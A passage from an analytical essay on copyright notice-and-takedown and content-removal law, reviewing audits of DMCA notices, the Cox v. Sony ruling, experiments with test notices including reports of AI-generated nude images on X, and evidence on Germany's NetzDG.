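Some organisations often refuse removal requests. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76 per cent of the 21 requests it received in 2014, and Reddit rejected 62 per cent of 176. Both depend on unpaid contributors who may leave if their work disappears, which gives them a reason to avoid wrongful removals. Staff at other companies gave the same commercial reason, but many also felt obliged to protect users from abuse of the system. One large company sometimes had fifteen people look at a single difficult notice.

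The theory also predicts that small hosts give in more readily than large ones. The interviews don't settle this, but they suggest that the number of notices matters at least as much as the size of the company. Some large companies received few notices and read them all. A company that hosts AI models and gets a few hundred complaints a year could do the same, until senders automate their complaints. Several of the companies interviewed feared this automation and said they could not afford the filters that larger rivals had adopted voluntarily. If courts or copyright owners came to expect such filters from everyone, the largest companies would gain an advantage without a new law.

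Companies also follow similar procedures where section 512 doesn't apply. Many have used the section as a template for handling complaints about trademarks or abusive posts, and copyright owners have pressed payment and advertising companies to stop serving websites they accuse of piracy. In these cases, an accused person has only the appeal rights the company chooses to offer.

These accounts come from companies that agreed to talk, nearly always in confidence, and the companies may have described their own conduct too favorably. Urban and colleagues did not interview accused users, obviously abusive senders of notices, or notorious pirate sites.

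### Wrong films and dead websites

For the larger audit, Urban and colleagues obtained every unredacted notice the Lumen archive had received from May to October 2013. One notice can list hundreds of web addresses, so the 288,675 notices contained about 108.3 million separate requests. Google's web search had received 99.8 per cent of them. The researchers and a team of law students checked a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand, comparing the work each sender claimed to own with the page the sender wanted Google to stop listing.

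In 4.2 per cent of the sampled requests, the page plainly did not contain the work the sender was trying to protect. If the sample is representative, senders made about 4.5 million such requests in six months. BPI, the British record industry's trade body, targeted the film *The House of Usher* in a request meant to protect the singer Usher's work. An agent for HBO mistook an episode of *New Girl* for the series *Girls*. One company, MarkMonitor/DtecNet, also sent more than 57,000 requests about four file-sharing sites that had shut down in 2012.

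In the study's most quoted finding, 28.4 per cent of requests raised questions about their validity. The most common problem, in 15.4 per cent of the sample, was that the request might not meet the statute's basic requirements, usually because it did not clearly identify the work or the copy. Some of these requests pointed to a page of search results that listed several works. In 7.3 per cent, there was a possible fair use defence, often because the target was a remix, a mashup or a cover version. In 2.3 per cent, the complaint seemed to concern something other than copyright, such as a trademark. Some requests had more than one problem, but the 28.4 per cent total counts each request only once.

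Search Engine Land's *Columbia University researchers claim 28% of Google’s URL takedown requests are invalid* made the result sound firmer than it was, since the researchers had called the requests "questionable". TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* kept their word and treated the 4.2 per cent as part of the 28.4. The paper is inconsistent about whether the smaller figure is included in the larger, but its summary puts the questionable share at "nearly 30%", which fits only if it is.

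### Image search and one determined sender

Film studios and record companies, or agents working for them, sent most of the web search requests. To see what other people send, Urban and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search. Nearly all came from individuals and small businesses. The reviewers had doubts about 70.2 per cent of the requests in this sample.

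One woman, whom the researchers give the pseudonym Ella Miller, had sent 52.9 per cent of the requests in the sample. She lived in Sweden and was involved in an online dispute about modelling photographs of her. Most of her requests pointed to written posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening, and none was a real copyright complaint. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to 36.8 per cent. Of the remaining requests, 15.1 per cent might not have been about copyright, 11.6 per cent raised a possible fair use defence, and in 6.1 per cent it was unclear whether the sender owned the work.

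The lower total better describes a typical sender, but the higher one reflects the work for a company that has to process every request. Across all Google services, Miller sent nearly a million in six months. She may well have had a genuine grievance. Copyright was the wrong law for it, but anyone could fill in the form, and the company had a reason to act on it. People who find fake nudes of themselves have similar reasons to send copyright notices, though they often don't own the copyright in the pictures.

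Urban had carried out a similar audit with Laura Quilter in 2006, when people still wrote most notices individually.

| Sample | Size | Share with problems |
|---|---|---|
| Urban and Quilter, 2002–2005 | 876 notices | 31% raised serious questions about the claim; nearly 10% did not meet the statute's requirements |
| Web search, 2013 | 1,826 requests | 28.4% |
| Image search, 2013 | 1,732 requests | 70.2% |
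| Image search without Miller | About 800 requests | 36.8% |

The two studies use different categories, so a gap of a few points means little. But doubtful claims were common before software sent most of the notices, so it is hard to blame automation for all of them. Software clearly increased the volume of notices. Google received only 1,354 requests to remove search results between 2001 and 2008.

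Daniel Seng's 2014 study traced the change in more than half a million notices sent between 2001 and 2012. By 2012, agents were sending at least nine in ten notices. Google gives "trusted" status to senders with a record of accurate notices, but in Seng's data it granted 96.2 per cent of their requests, slightly below the overall rate of 97.5 per cent. For three of those senders, the rate was below 86 per cent.

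### Which of the critics' objections hold

Copyright owners' allies attacked the study within weeks. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, written for a George Mason University centre that supports intellectual property rights, Madigan and Hartline (2016) called it "a policy piece masquerading as an independent study".

They are right that a sample made up almost entirely of requests to Google's search engine is a poor guide to other companies. Google removes only the link, so the page stays online and its owner may never know. A model host that deletes a file removes that copy itself, but it can first inspect the file and ask the uploader about it. The image search sample is a better guide to the kind of complaint individuals send, and about 40 per cent of its targets, leaving Miller aside, were on social media, personal websites or blogs. It still doesn't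 show how a host would respond.

Urban and colleagues acknowledge that a "questionable" request may still be valid. A cover version is not automatically fair use. Google may also be able to find the right file from a vague request, and Madigan and Hartline take its 97.5 per cent compliance rate as a sign that it can. But we would expect the same rate if Google rarely checked requests. A request that names a whole page of search results may also remove lawful items along with the unlawful one.

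The most important objection is that the study counts requests rather than wrongful removals, so it cannot show how much lawful material people lost. Google's compliance rate allows a rough estimate of how many mistaken requests it granted. If Google also rejected 2.5 per cent of requests in this period, it granted at least about 1.8 million that named the wrong work, or 1.7 per cent of the total, even if every rejected request had made that mistake. But a mistaken request can still target unlawful material. In one case, Paramount's agent complained about *An Officer and a Gentleman* but pointed to a copy of *Anchorman*, which is also a Paramount film. More than two-thirds of the requests targeted file-sharing sites, where the wrong film was often probably a pirated copy too.

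Other objections are weaker. Madigan and Hartline complain that 1,826 requests are a tiny fraction of 108 million, but the precision of a random sample depends on its size, not on its share of the total, and the stated margin of error is 2.29 percentage points. They also suspect that the researchers picked out interesting notices, apparently confusing the main sample with the separate one from image search. The reviewers could not see the disputed material in 26 per cent of the main sample, and in those cases they gave the sender the benefit of the doubt. Google had also withheld duplicates and some rejected requests. Both choices probably made the notices look better than they were.

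The critics also point out that the study never measures whether the system reduces piracy, which is a serious gap. An audit of notices cannot find infringing files that nobody reported, or count those that reappeared after removal. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) notes that people with a particular interest in free expression produced many of the over-removal studies, and hopes for more data from copyright owners and others harmed by online material. Google partly funded the 2016 study, although the researchers say it had no control over their methods or results.

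Madigan and Hartline also doubt that more human review would make notices more accurate. The image search results partly support this, since people wrote those requests and made more mistakes than the software did. But most of these people had little experience of copyright law. Trained staff might do better, like the reviewers who spotted *The House of Usher* in seconds.

### Why so few people object

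Interviews by Urban and colleagues suggest that counter-notices are rare, though one would expect many if many notices were bad. Only one of the companies and senders they interviewed received more than a handful a year. Many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of notices. The two audits found no counter-notices either, but that means little, because a search engine does not have to notify the people who could send one.

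One explanation for why users rarely send counter-notices is that most notices are right, and people who shared a pirated film know they have no case. The companies mostly thought that users were frightened or did not understand the law. One said that typical notices were so threatening that users were too afraid to reply. A counter-notice risks a lawsuit from a company with far more money, and it reveals the user's name and address. One company described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who had complained about their ex-wives' pictures to find out where the women lived. The delay also discourages people, since a campaign video restored after two weeks may come back too late for the election.

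One company observed that users often ignored their first two strikes but fought the third, which would have closed their account. This suggests that many users don't contest a removal because one item isn't worth the trouble, rather than because they accept that they were wrong. Their objections to the third strike were not necessarily justified, since users who did infringe also want to keep their accounts.

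Some counter-notices are abusive. One sender submitted nearly 9,000 notices to Google over two years and received seven counter-notices. It blamed two on its own mistakes and said the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew it would never sue them in those countries. Madigan and Hartline argue that the procedure favours people who abuse it, because the copyright owner must start an expensive lawsuit within days or the material goes back up. They also object that a few anonymous interviews are weak evidence for calling counter-notices a failure.

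The interviews cannot give a reliable rate at which users contest removals. Even a reliable rate would not show how often hosts make mistakes, because innocent users have good reasons to keep quiet and some guilty ones have little to fear from objecting. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending hosts test notices about material they already know to be lawful or unlawful.

### *Cox v. Sony* and what remains of the incentive

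All of these studies took place while American companies believed that ignoring notices could make them liable for what their users did. The Supreme Court weakened that belief on March 25, 2026, when it threw out the billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox.

Sony and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014, using MarkMonitor to trace the accounts. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with polite warnings. In two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A court had already ruled that this policy was too lax to qualify for the safe harbor. A jury then awarded nearly $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works. Until then, appeals courts had generally held a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. A lower court had found that Cox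 materially contributed by continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing.

The Supreme Court now requires intent, which a copyright owner can show in only two ways. The company must have induced the infringement, or its service must be "tailored to that infringement". The file-sharing company Grokster induced infringement by marketing its software to people looking for free music. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use. Sony won a similar case in 1984 because its Betamax video recorder had substantial lawful uses, as internet access does.

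Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the new rule leaves companies no reason to meet the safe harbor's conditions. She wrote that the majority "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". According to the Mass Law Blog, she also noted that Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would no longer "do anything at all" under the new rule. The two justices would have kept liability for companies that knowingly and intentionally help a wrongdoer. They did not think Cox had done so, because it could not tell who in a household or on a university network had copied the music.

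Justice Clarence Thomas responded for the majority that the safe harbor is only a defence and does not create liability. *Getting Online Copyright Right* agrees with him, comparing an internet access provider to a power company, and argues that the DMCA still has practical effect.

Sotomayor's worry is well founded for access providers, but the ruling also most clearly reduces the pressure to punish innocent people in their case. *Observations on Cox v. Sony* points out that the lower court's rule could have forced a provider to disconnect a whole library because of one reader. Cox itself had not been overzealous, probably because each subscriber paid a monthly fee. That fits the prediction that companies under-enforce when a customer is worth a lot to them.

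*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that a host may be directly liable for an infringing file it stores. It may also be vicariously liable if it profits from the infringement and could have stopped it. Neither kind of liability requires intent, and *Cox* did not change either one. The safe harbor protects hosts against both, so Ochoa expects them to keep their notice procedures. He also expects copyright owners to look for ways around the ruling, and one court has already distinguished it.

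Even a large drop in a host's legal risk might not change what it deletes. In the earlier example, the host removed any picture with more than a 0.07 per cent chance of infringing. If *Cox* cut the host's chance of having to pay from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the threshold would rise only to about 0.7 per cent. The host would still remove nearly everything people complained about, because a wrongful removal costs it nothing.

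The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies and social platforms over users' infringements. A model host could still face a claim that its service is tailored to infringement, depending on what it hosts and how people use it. The ruling does not reduce the penalties in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

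## Experiments with test notices and altered rules

Since 2003, researchers have sent hosts test notices, at first on a very small scale. These are false complaints about plainly lawful material, so the researchers know that any removal is a mistake.

### Two dead authors and their invented heirs

In 2003 Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung, researchers at Oxford, put a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one hosted by a large American internet provider and the other by a British one. The copyright had expired long before, and according to *Study*, a news item from EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, the page opened with a statement that the text was "freely available throughout the web". The researchers then complained to both companies in the name of a nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation.

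Ahlert (2004) recounts in *How Liberty was lost on the internet* that the British company removed the page almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions. In a mailing list email, *more on copyright takedown experiment*, Ahlert (2004) explained that the team gave up on the American company after two exchanges because continuing would have meant lying under penalty of perjury. He believed that the American company's staff were following a standard procedure and had not looked at the page. The test therefore produced one wrongful removal and one unfinished case. A later evidence review by Erickson and Kretschmer states that providers removed the material "in nearly all cases", but Ahlert's account does not support this.

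Sjoera Nas, of the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, ran a larger version in the summer of 2004, described in *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004). Her group placed an 1871 text by Multatuli, one of the best-known Dutch writers, with ten Dutch providers. The first line of the page gave the date, and a note at the bottom identified the work as being in the public domain. The group then complained from a free Hotmail address in the name of a made-up society of the author's heirs.

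Seven of the ten providers removed the text. One did so within three hours and told its customer on the phone that the infringement was a fact. Another sent the complainant the customer's address, telephone number and year of birth, which the complainant had not asked for. Two sent the complainant a questionnaire and told the customer to take the page down, although the completed form contained no new argument.

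Only one of the three remaining providers, XS4ALL, showed any sign of having read the page. Its lawyer replied that the author had been dead for more than a century. Another, UPC, distrusted the complaint's Hotmail address. The third, Freeler, never dealt with the complaint, so the text stayed up. Freeler would presumably have ignored a complaint about a pirated film too, so testing with only lawful material cannot distinguish a careful host from a negligent one.

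XS4ALL wrote its questionnaire during a years-long court fight with Scientology, which had tried to make it remove a customer's pages. The two providers that sent a questionnaire and then gave in had copied XS4ALL's form almost unchanged, but did not do the checking that went with it.

Seven out of ten is a rough figure, because the sample was small and Nas did not draw it at random. Even with a random sample of ten, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 35 and 93 per cent. She also had the invented customer ignore every message, to see what providers would do on their own. One of the seven providers had asked him whether he had permission and planned to send the complainant to the police or the courts if the customer said yes, so a real customer who answered might have kept his page.

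### Real websites in India

For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately flawed notices to seven prominent search engines and hosts, soon after India had given such companies 36 hours to act on complaints. He concluded that six removed more than they should have.

In one case he asked a search engine to drop three websites that he said promoted gambling. The company's lawyers replied after 120 hours, arguing at length that the new rules did not apply to search engines. The company removed the three sites anyway, along with all their subpages, more than 2,000 for each site. The reply came well after the deadline, so lack of time does not explain the removal well. The company seems to have thought it was probably in the right but saw no reason to risk being wrong.

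Dara's results are harder to score than the Dutch ones because he complained about other people's existing pages. Two of the three sites offered online gambling, which may have been illegal in India. He counts the removal as excessive because those two also had sections for games of skill, such as chess, without prize money, and because the third only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. These judgments are reasonable but rest on his own reading of Indian law. His method also removed real owners' websites from the search results. He wrote to all three owners afterwards, and the only one who answered had never heard of the complaint.

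### A takedown game with mazes

Tests like these show how companies behave under an existing rule. To find out what a different rule would do, researchers have to change the rule for some people and keep it for others, which is much easier in a laboratory. In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) had 148 students at Tilburg University play a game that imitates notice and takedown.

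The students played in pairs, one as the provider and the other as the creator, although the instructions called them player A and player B and never mentioned the internet. In each round the provider saw a maze and had 15 seconds to say whether there was a way through. "Yes" stood for taking an item down and "no" for keeping it up. Half the mazes had a way through, and these represented unlawful items. The creator could study the same maze for 30 seconds, because people usually know more about their own material than a host does.

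Both players began each round with 10 tokens. A takedown cost the creator 4 tokens, whether it was right or wrong, and cost the provider nothing. If the provider kept an unlawful item, its chance of losing everything it had earned in that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. If the provider could not solve a maze, keeping the item therefore had an expected cost of up to 2.5 tokens.

The creator could pay 2 tokens to object. The computer passed on only a quarter of objections, to imitate how little attention companies give them. If an objection got through, the provider could reconsider, and it lost 1 token if it refused to reverse the takedown. A creator who accepted a takedown finished the round with 6 tokens. One who objected finished with 8 if the objection got through and the provider reversed the takedown, and with 4 otherwise. That averages 5 at best, so even a creator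 who was certain of being right could expect to lose money by objecting.

The providers got 28 per cent of their decisions wrong in the 15 practice rounds and 42 per cent wrong afterwards. Wrongful takedowns made up 72 per cent of the later mistakes, a larger share than in the practice rounds. The students playing providers had learned that accuracy was not rewarded. Creators learned something similar, and the share of takedowns they objected to fell from 20 to 12 per cent. Even 12 per cent is far more than in real life, where Fiala and Husovec say counter-notices often follow under 1 per cent of removals.

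In the decision model's terms, these providers gained nothing from keeping an item and lost almost nothing from a wrongful removal. The students behaved much as the theory predicts for people with those incentives. But Fiala and Husovec built the incentives into the game, so the result cannot show how many real hosts face them. A host that makes $1,000 from a popular model, for example, has a financial reason to keep it.

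### Making the provider pay for its mistakes

About half the students then played 15 more rounds with an extra step. A creator whose objection had failed could pay 5 tokens to take the case to an outside dispute body, which always gave the right answer. If the creator won, the provider had to reverse its decision and pay the creator 8 tokens. A creator who objected and then went to the dispute body finished with 11 tokens after a win and minus 1 after a loss. Since accepting the takedown left the creator with 6 tokens, going to the dispute body was worthwhile only for a creator who was at least 58 per cent sure of winning.

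| | Without the dispute body | With the dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' first decisions that were wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Lawful items that providers first took down | about 57% | about 37% |
| Unlawful items that providers first left up | about 26% | about 38% |
| Takedowns that creators objected to | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |

The prospect of paying made providers remove fewer lawful items, but they also seem to have left more unlawful ones up. The overall drop in wrong first decisions was small enough to be due to chance. After providers had reconsidered some of their decisions, 36 per cent were still wrong. The dispute body's rulings reduced that to 25 per cent, which accounts for 11 of the 17 percentage points of improvement. But Fiala and Husovec had programmed this body to decide instantly and never make a mistake. A real one would take longer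 and make some mistakes. Husovec had proposed this remedy himself in 2016, and the experiment tests it under highly favourable conditions.

The gain also looks smaller when Fiala and Husovec compare the students who had the dispute body with the same students' practice rounds. Correct outcomes rose only from 70 to 75 per cent, which was not statistically significant. They attribute this to providers making more mistakes as they gain experience, so the practice rounds make the old rule look better than it is. The other group's results fit this explanation.

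The dispute body improved providers' first decisions only when the maze was easy. On easy mazes, 74 per cent of those decisions were right with the dispute body and 61 per cent without it. On difficult mazes, the figures were 55 and 56 per cent. A provider that has to pay for its mistakes will check more carefully, but that helps only if checking can settle the question. Deciding from a picture whether the woman in it consented is similarly difficult for a moderator.

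The game also has no player for the person an unlawful item harms, such as the subject of an intimate image. Creators had no reason to complain about unlawful items that stayed up, and hardly ever did, so most of the remaining errors were probably of that kind. Fiala and Husovec found that the dispute body moved about a token per round from providers to creators and left their combined earnings nearly unchanged. Those earnings don't include the harm unlawful items do to other people. For intimate images, a dispute body would have to hear complaints from the subject as well as the uploader.

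Fiala and Husovec warn that if the payment is too high, providers might keep unlawful material up to avoid it. They think field experiments would be the best way to set the fees. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act included a version of the remedy, with certified outside bodies and reimbursement for users who win.

### Nude images on X, reported in two ways

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested X with nude pictures they had generated with AI of five women who did not exist. They used face-recognition software and reverse image searches to check that the faces matched no real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts.

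The researchers then reported every post in the name of the woman it supposedly showed. For 25 posts, they used X's form for non-consensual nudity and wrote that the picture showed the woman filing the report, without her consent. For the other 25, they used the copyright form and wrote that she owned the picture. X's policy banned sexual deepfakes and called for the immediate and permanent suspension of the original poster. No federal law at the time required X to remove such images, but it could have lost the safe harbor by ignoring a valid copyright notice.

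| | Copyright form | Non-consensual nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts that X removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Action against the five accounts | All temporarily suspended | None |

The 25 removals were probably not 25 separate decisions, because X took down all the copies of any one picture within minutes of each other. But even if we count one decision for each picture and form, a split this clean would happen by chance only once in 252. The researchers sent the copyright reports about a week after the nudity reports, but that doesn't explain the result, since the nudity reports were still unanswered at the time.

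Liability is the most likely reason for the difference. X had almost nothing to gain from keeping the pictures, which drew about eight views each in three weeks, but the nudity reports still failed. A host may leave an item up even when it doesn't profit from it, because reading reports takes staff time and X had little reason to use that time without the threat of a penalty. However, the copyright form also asked for a street address, a signature and a link to the original, and X may handle copyright claims with separate staff or software. The audit cannot separate the effect of fearing damages from the effect of the system X built to avoid them, though X would have had much less reason to build that system without the law.

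The copyright half of the audit also completes the test that the Oxford researchers abandoned. The five women who claimed to own the pictures were fictitious, and X accepted all 25 of their claims. In a trial run, X had responded to a very short copyright message by asking for more information, so it was checking that the forms were complete, but it seems not to have checked whether the claims were true. Someone could presumably have used the same form to remove a stranger's lawful photograph.

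Even the copyright route would require a victim to find and report every copy of a picture. In another trial run, Li and colleagues found that when they reported one copy, X left an identical copy up, even on the same account.

Other hosts may respond differently. In *A Law of One's Own*, a companion study of intimate images and the copyright procedure, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that only 4 per cent of web addresses came down within 48 hours across the hosts they examined. The sites most often reported for non-commercial images were small. A small site that doesn't expect to be sued has little reason to act on a copyright notice, just as X had little reason to act on its own nudity policy.

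### After the law changed

The audit describes X as it was before May 19, 2026, when the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty took effect. If liability explains the contrast, the nudity form should now work about as well as the copyright form did. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, Hindi (2026) quotes the lead researcher, Qiwei Li, as saying that legal pressure works and platform goodwill doesn't. Li also warned that fast mandatory removals risk "collateral damage", and that victims still have to find and report every copy themselves.

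A new audit could measure both effects by adding reports about plainly lawful pictures. It would also have to allow for differences between platforms' reporting forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, a survey of reporting routes from when the duty began, lists Bluesky as accepting deepfake reports only from logged-in users. A victim without a Bluesky account would have found it harder to report a deepfake there than the researchers did on X.

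None of these experiments used an AI model or an app as the reported item, but the design would carry over fairly easily. A researcher could train an image model on her own face, upload it to a model host with a statement that she consents, and have a colleague complain that it shows someone else. If the host deleted the file, that would be a wrongful removal. Testing for under-enforcement is harder, because a working model of a real person who has not consented could do harm as soon as a stranger downloads it. Li and colleagues avoided this problem on X by using invented faces and accounts that almost nobody followed. But people find files on a model host by searching, so even a new account could attract downloads.

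## Before-and-after evidence from Germany's NetzDG

On January 1, 2018, Germany began threatening large social networks with fines of up to €50 million under the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) for failing to remove unlawful posts. The law changed the incentives of real companies on a known date, which no laboratory game can do. If the theory of collateral censorship is right, the networks' reviewers should have become less careful with complaints and deleted more doubtful but lawful posts.

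The most direct test would be for lawyers to judge samples of posts that the networks removed before and after the law. None of the large statistical studies of NetzDG had such samples. Researchers instead used the companies' counts of complaints, the language of tweets that stayed up, and comments that disappeared from public pages five years later.

### What the networks had to do

More than a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and hateful posts about them spread on social networks. Heiko Maas, then justice minister, first got Facebook, Google and Twitter to promise to remove most unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Jugendschutz.net, which monitors youth protection online, then tested each platform with about 200 reports. *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) reports that YouTube removed 90 per cent of the reported items, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter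 1 per cent. Maas used these results to justify a law.

NetzDG applied to commercial social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. Each had to offer a complaint channel and publish a report on complaints every six months. Once someone complained, the network had 24 hours to remove or block a manifestly unlawful post. For other unlawful posts it generally had seven days, or longer if the case was still unclear. The law covered 21 existing speech offences, including incitement to hatred, insult and the use of Nazi symbols, and created no new ones.

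NetzDG allowed fines only for systemic failures, such as repeatedly mishandling complaints, and not for a single wrong decision. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, by contrast, allows a penalty for each violation, so a host can work out what leaving up one doubtful picture might cost. Under NetzDG, one doubtful post added almost nothing to the risk of a fine, so a network had less reason to delete it. But by late 2018 the government had still not explained what counted as a systemic failure, and a cautious manager might have deleted doubtful posts to reduce the risk of one.

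Fines were rare. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) notes that only one had taken final legal effect by September 2021. Facebook paid that fine, €5 million, for an erroneous report on its complaints, not for leaving posts up.

NetzDG had no penalty for removing lawful posts, but users could sue over such removals, and several did. In 2018, courts in Munich and Offenburg ruled that Facebook could not delete posts that were lawful in Germany, while courts in Frankfurt and Dresden let it enforce its own stricter rules. A wrongful removal could therefore cost a network more in Germany than in the United States, where Section 230 blocks most such suits, though the amount was hard to predict.

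The first draft of the law would also have required networks to block re-uploads of deleted material. Lawmakers dropped this duty after the industry and free-expression groups argued that it violated EU law, so each new copy needed a new complaint. The Counter Extremism Project, a group that fights extremist propaganda, found that 91 per cent of the Islamic State videos it examined on YouTube had been uploaded more than once.

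### Half a million complaints

Echikson and Knodt wrote their study for CEPS, a Brussels think tank, with support from the Counter Extremism Project. They collected the companies' reports for the first six months of 2018.

| Platform | Items removed | Items reported | Share removed | Removals made within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 28,645 | 264,818 | 10.8% | 93.8% |
| YouTube | 58,297 | 241,827 | 24.1% | 93.0% |
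| Facebook | 362 | 1,704 | 21.2% | 76.4% |
| Change.org | 332 | 1,257 | 26.4% | 92.7% |

(The study prints 27.1 per cent for YouTube, but its own counts work out at 24.1.)

Echikson and Knodt concluded that NetzDG had not pushed the networks into a "take down, ask later" approach. The figures support them to that extent, because Google's reviewers at YouTube rejected about three-quarters of NetzDG complaints and so were not deleting whatever people asked them to delete. Google granted 97.5 per cent of copyright requests in Seng's data, but some gap is to be expected, since those requests mostly came from professional agents, whereas any annoyed user could file a NetzDG complaint.

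Facebook received so few complaints because users could reach its form only after several clicks through a help page, while YouTube and Twitter put theirs next to each post. The theory predicts that platforms under a notice rule will make their forms hard to find. The low volume also made careful review practical. Facebook had 65 people working on fewer than 300 complaints a month, and they asked outside lawyers for advice 54 times.

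Change.org, a petition site with annual revenue of about half a million euros, spent around €5,000 and 30 working days setting up its system. That burden was modest, but the site received only about 200 complaints a month, and its staff sometimes gave them priority over complaints from other countries.

We can't tell from these numbers how many lawful posts the networks removed. Suppose 5 per cent of the items people reported to Twitter were unlawful, or about 13,200. Twitter removed 28,645, so at least 15,400 of the items it removed were lawful. If 20 per cent were unlawful, it left at least 24,300 unlawful items up. The same removal rate is compatible with a lot of over-removal, a lot of under-enforcement, or both, and nobody outside the company had checked which posts were unlawful.

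The companies' own rules make the counts even harder to interpret. Facebook's reviewers first checked whether a reported post broke its community standards. If it did, they deleted it worldwide and recorded it as a breach of those standards. If it didn't, they checked it against German law, and blocked it only in Germany if it was illegal there. In six months Facebook blocked 74 posts in Germany for incitement to hatred and removed about six million items worldwide under its own hate-speech rules. If fear of NetzDG made reviewers apply those rules more strictly, the extra removals would be counted in the six million. Twitter's staff, by contrast, judged German complaints against the German law from the start.

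An episode from the law's first days shows how the labels can mislead. Twitter and Facebook removed a post by Beatrix von Storch, a politician in the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), that accused the Cologne police of appeasing "barbaric, gang-raping Muslim hordes of men". Twitter blocked the post under German law, then cited its own standards when it suspended the account of *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that had mocked the post. The suspension looks more like over-removal than the block does, but a count of legal removals would miss it. Echikson and Knodt found no further press reports of dubious removals by November 2018. That is weak reassurance, because newspapers rarely report the removal of an ordinary user's comment.

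A simple comparison of 2017 with 2018 would also miss changes the networks made in advance. Under a voluntary EU code, two German organisations repeatedly reported hate speech to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The networks removed 52 per cent of the reported items in December 2016 and 100 per cent about a year later, before any fine was possible. The second figure comes from little more than 200 items, but it suggests that the threat of a law, along with the code and bad publicity, had already increased removals.

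### What the government's evaluators could not see

The justice ministry commissioned a legal evaluation, *Evaluation des NetzDG* (Eifert, von Landenberg-Roberg and colleagues, 2020), which relied on questionnaires, legal literature and court rulings. The book version, *Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz in der Bewährung* (Theß, Wienfort and colleagues), concludes that the law makes an important contribution to fighting hate speech.

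The ministry's evaluation was more guarded about over-removal, which the German debate calls "overblocking". A parliamentary question by the liberal FDP (2021), then in opposition, quotes its judgment that the widespread belief in systematic overblocking remains "mere speculation" without a thorough review of content. Without such a review, it is also speculation to say that systematic overblocking does not occur. The government nevertheless wrote in its September 2020 report that it saw no signs of overblocking. According to Andres and Slivko, the government also conceded in that report that it lacked the data to assess the quality of the networks' decisions.

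In March 2021 a team led by the media lawyer Marc Liesching published an uncommissioned evaluation. Liesching, Funke and colleagues' *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung* criticises the ministry's method and tries to fill the gap with criteria for when a removal counts as overblocking. Such criteria matter because two people can agree on every fact about a deleted insult and still disagree about whether the deletion was excessive, if the insult was lawful but broke the network's rules.

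The authorities also ran their own tests. *NetzDG Monitoring 1.HJ2020* (2021) describes a round from the first half of 2020, in which testers were to report criminal posts to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. The posts fell into three groups: banned propaganda and symbols, incitement and depictions of violence, and insult or defamation. The Dutch Multatuli experiment, by contrast, used only a lawful text. Tests that use only criminal posts can detect under-enforcement but not over-removal, because a network that deleted every reported post would get a perfect score.

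### Less hateful tweets

To test whether NetzDG reduced hate speech, economists compared people it affected a lot with people it affected less.

Andres and Slivko compared Germany with Austria, where NetzDG did not apply. They drew random samples of Twitter users who followed the AfD or its Austrian counterpart, the Freedom Party, and kept the 1,337 whose location they could establish. These users posted about 160,000 tweets about migration or religion between July 2016 and June 2019. The researchers used Perspective, a Google program, to score each tweet from 0 to 1 on qualities such as "severe toxicity", which measures how hateful and aggressive a tweet is.

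In Germany the average score for severe toxicity fell from 0.33 before the law to 0.29 afterwards. In the comparison group it stayed at 0.28. The raw effect of the law is the difference between the two changes:

(0.29 − 0.33) − (0.28 − 0.28) = −0.04

Some of that came from differences in who was tweeting and when. After Andres and Slivko controlled for each user's habits, the month, the age of the account and events such as terrorist attacks, the effect was about −0.02. Scores for attacks on people's identity fell by 0.03, from an average of 0.57. Threats did not change significantly. Hateful tweets fell by roughly 10 per cent, or about one fewer identity attack per user each month. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected if the law was the cause.

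The researchers collected the tweets in May 2020, so their data exclude tweets that Twitter had already deleted, and they acknowledge that this prevents them from analysing over-deletion. They still argue that their results don't point to it, because the effect appears only in tweets about migration and religion. But an overcautious moderator would be more likely to remove lawful posts about migration than posts about football, so over-removal would produce the same pattern.

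The change was also concentrated among tweets with mid-range hate scores, while the number of extremely hateful tweets barely changed. Andres and Slivko interpret this as users toning down their language. They may well be right, but rude but lawful tweets also tend to score in the middle, and a law against criminal posts should have had most of its effect on the most hateful tweets.

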